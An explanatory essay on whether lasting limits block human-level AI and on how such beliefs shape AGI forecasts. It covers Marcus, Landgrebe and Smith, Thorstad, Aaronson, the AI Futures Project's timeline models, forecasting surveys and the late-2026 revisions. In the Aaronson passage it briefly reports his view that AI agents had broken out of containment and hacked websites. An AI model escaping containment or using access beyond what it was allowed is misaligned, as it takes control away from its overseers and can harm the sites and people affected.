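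The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on inputs like their training examples and badly on others. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it typically answered 1110. A person who had seen the same examples would probably guess the rule "repeat the input". Marcus thinks networks need an added system of symbols, with rules that apply to any value of a variable, as in algebra. Transformers that fail on inputs longer than their training examples seem to have a similar weakness, but nobody has proved that it will stop them from matching people at ordinary work.

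In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the much stronger claim that no computer, whatever its design, can reproduce human intelligence. They start from the premise that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body. A computer can run only mathematical models, and they argue that no such model can capture a complex system well enough to reproduce what it does. The parts of such a system change as they interact, its behaviour depends on context, and its past isn't a representative sample of its future.

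Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak where it moves from "nobody can model the brain adequately" to "no machine can do what people do". AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a machine might likewise do human work without modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argued in 2019 that Turing machines can't pass the Turing test. But in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that five minutes is too short, but they would then need to specify how long is enough.

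### Limits set by the world

Other arguments place the obstacle outside the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, claim that people already forecast about as well as anyone can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an optimist's version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output. Several things limit those returns: cells grow at their own pace regardless of the biologist's intelligence, some data don't exist yet, some systems are chaotic, and laws and the need for consent slow down experiments on people. Amodei still thought that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

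The philosopher David Thorstad is much more doubtful about rapid growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they would then improve themselves until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. American drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, between 1971 and 2014, but they needed more people and money to do it because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

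Another reason is bottlenecks. If AI makes a share *p* of some work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the overall speedup is 5.3. Even if AI did its nine-tenths of the job instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an intelligence explosion already build diminishing returns into their models. The outcome depends on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and nothing else holds it back. If each doubling of the software's efficiency requires 41% more research than the one before, the doublings speed up, because the AI researchers are twice as productive by then and finish in 71% of the time the last doubling took. If each doubling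 requires four times as much research, it takes twice as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings slow down only if each requires more than twice as much research as the one before.

Someone could also accept his whole argument and still expect AI to match the best human researchers within a few years.

### Theorems far above human ability

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, warns in his blog's banner that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every answer in parallel. He takes such limits seriously. But like Gwern, he doesn't think they limit machines to roughly human ability, since they plausibly constrain brains too.

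Aaronson has become more worried about AI, though he has not changed his mind about any theorem. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or solved famous mathematical problems. By September 2026 he thought both had happened. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated to account for the news since then.

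On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read in full. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, bets that the proof will stand, though he wants known weaknesses in Lean fixed. He now calls P versus NP the "Final Boss" among the problems mathematicians have cared about.

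The proof fits the view that the theorems allow machines far more capable than present ones, because nothing in Gödel's or Turing's work ruled it out. It is weaker evidence that machines can far surpass people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months earlier, written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, but if it is correct, one person could also prove the result without AI.

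The same article raises the possibility that a machine could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That wouldn't surprise LeCun and Marcus. Aaronson and Gwern's view also allows for it, because a high limit on what computers can do in general doesn't guarantee that any particular network will get near it.

### Obstacles that only cause delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, treats limits mainly as matters of timing. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to date it. They start with the "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes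 the engineers, and assume that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. A current uplift of only 1.2 would delay that date by a year, and a doubling time of ten months would delay it to early 2030.

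Those inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. But the formula always gives a finite answer as long as the uplift is above 1 and keeps doubling. The group's full model contains the same assumption in another form. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group rejected a version in which people always do some important coding tasks, because they think AI will eventually be able to do all of them.

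Members of the group adjust their forecasts for obstacles the model leaves out. Eli Lifland lengthened his timeline because good training data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Epoch AI's estimates of power, chips and data are similar, since they put a size and a date on each shortage. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar kind of argument for a slowdown. He estimated that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, developers need about 10,000 times more computing to get the gain that comes from letting a model think 100 times longer. His estimate implies that further progress is expensive, not that it is impossible.

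### Where the views come apart

Forecasters disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. LeCun criticizes networks that predict text, while the AI Futures Project forecasts what a company can do with a network, its tools and its memory. Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code had vindicated him, because the code supplies the symbols he had always said were missing. Either side could claim the Riemann proof as a win, since a neural network found it and a program that follows strict logical rules checked it. If Marcus made a bet with an admirer of neural networks, they would need to agree beforehand on whether such a combination counts.

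Forecasters also disagree about which cases matter. Landgrebe and Smith want a machine that can cope with any situation a person might, including unprecedented ones. Gwern cares about the cases that occur in practice, and whether someone can redesign a task to avoid the bad ones. Each standard suits some uses. A company translating hotel reviews can tolerate an occasional strange sentence, but a bank can't ignore rare inputs when thieves are looking for them.

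The standard of success has a large effect on forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need little originality. At 90% reliability, the expected length falls to hours or days. Two people could accept both estimates and still disagree about whether AI can do a programmer's job.

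Evidence from everyday work favours the more cautious forecasters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. Such data is a useful check on benchmarks, but people tend to give a tool harder jobs as it improves, which could hide some of the improvement. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail.

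Forecasters also disagree about whether past trends will survive the next shortage. People who trusted the trends have done well lately. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events, predicted some of the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own 2025 forecasts were also too slow.

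A trend can fit the data well until something it depends on runs out. Thorstad's example is a model from 1960 that fitted the growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Eighteen months in which AI companies could still buy most of the chips and power they wanted are weak evidence about what happens when they can't.

### How a view of limits enters a forecast

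A simple formula separates beliefs about limits from beliefs about engineering:

P(ability by year *T*) = P(no lasting bar) × P(practical obstacles gone by *T*, given no lasting bar)

A lasting bar is anything that would keep the ability out of reach however long people tried. A theorem that proves the exact task impossible is a lasting bar, so it makes the first factor zero. If developers could escape a design limit by changing the design, that limit is not a lasting bar, and the time they would need belongs in the second factor.

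Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree completely about engineering, but Ana puts the chance that no lasting barrier exists at 95% and Ben puts it at 50%.

| Year | Practical obstacles gone | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.4 | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| 2040 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 2100 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Their forecasts differ by 18 percentage points for 2030 and 45 for 2100. Disagreements about limits therefore show up most clearly in long-range forecasts. Readers can infer little about a forecaster's reasons from a 2030 forecast alone. For example, a third person who shares Ana's 95% but gives the engineering only a 21% chance of being done by 2030 would also arrive at 20%.

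If learned systems still lack the ability at the end of 2030, Ana and Ben should both become more pessimistic. Ana's estimate of the chance that no barrier exists should fall only from 95% to 92%, because she already thought the engineering would probably be slow. Ben's should fall from 50% to about 38%.

The first factor depends heavily on the ability and the machine. LeCun would put it near 1 for human-level AI of some kind and near 0 for human-level AI from a language model alone. Landgrebe and Smith would put it near 0 for both. Thorstad grants human-level AI but would give a low figure for a machine a thousand times more intelligent than people. In the AI Futures Project's coding model, it is 1 by assumption.

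Splitting a forecast into many more factors is riskier. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of ten steps, including better algorithms, cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no major war, and gets 0.4%. An average chance of 58% per step gives about that result, while 75% would give 6% and 90% would give 35%.

Critics of this method warn of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people tend to forget that the later steps are easier once the early ones have succeeded, or that there may be another route. For example, cheap AI would give investors a strong reason to build chip factories. The forecast's defenders reply that they allowed for this, and that their 46% estimate for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. The two-factor formula needs the same care, though with only two numbers it is easier to see what each one means.

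Answers to conditional questions can also show whether two people disagree about an event or about its consequences. In a pilot, METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical events happened.

### What the published forecasts measure

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most carefully defined forecast, which a standing panel of experts and superforecasters gave in April and May. To count as AGI, a system on sale must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that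 such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

News reports that mention only 2050 leave out the "if". Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall forecast:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. Someone who gives the 80% answer can put at most about 20% on a lasting barrier to AGI, since AGI can arrive only if no such barrier exists. Their actual figure is probably lower, because wars, bans and slow engineering could also account for some of the 20%.

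Since the question is about what a panel will agree on, a forecaster also has to predict the panel's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on an earlier survey after readers found an error in how it had presented answers to this kind of question, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Other forecasts use the same word for different events, or different words for similar ones. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports the forecast of the head of Google DeepMind, who uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In October, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027".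 Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to mark. The report marks its own predictions each year, and it counted two of its previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI, as defined above, exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
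| AI Futures Project, November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | None given | About 2028 or 2029 |
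| *State of AI Report*, October | "AGI", undefined | None given | 2027 |

A company could reach the AI Futures Project's research milestone years before AI met the panel's definition, which covers lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works mainly at a desk. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may therefore reflect different milestones rather than a disagreement. But automating all white-collar work is close to what the panel means by AGI, so forecasts of those two milestones do disagree.

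Most of these forecasts give dates without saying much about limits. The AI Futures Project does explain its reasons, which concern practical obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what might block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't include the answers. The panel's experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

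Surveys of researchers address limits more directly. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is an opinion about a design limit, or at least about present methods, and includes no date.

A smaller survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 asked 103 researchers about both. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. 66% believed that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have given both answers, so many researchers who think a breakthrough is needed expect it soon. The sample is too small, and the question too different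 from the AAAI's, to show whether opinion has changed since 2025.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates in the table are new. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published a report on the pace of progress there. The researchers concluded that progress, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, and that most of the increase came from AI itself.

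*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a surprise. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone, apparently by raising 2 to the power of 0.8. The same arithmetic would convert METR's range to about 1.2 to 2.4. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%.

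They then tried several ways of extending the new figures. Most of the simple methods gave a date between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. All of them now think 2027 is likely, whereas Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had previously put the chance of such a researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they have moved in the right direction but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people who were paying attention should have revised their forecasts months ago.

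None of this bears much on whether a lasting barrier exists. A faster pace raises the second factor in the formula, but someone who thinks language models lack a world model can accept that Anthropic is building better ones twice as fast and still hold that view.

The second factor has been unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several public forecasters. During 2025 only Todd moved his date closer, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since even careful forecasters can move their dates by more than a year in three months, their medians need wide margins of error.

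Outsiders also can't check the evidence behind the latest move. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying the data could help competitors. METR depends on the company's cooperation for this access. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the findings, said the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".
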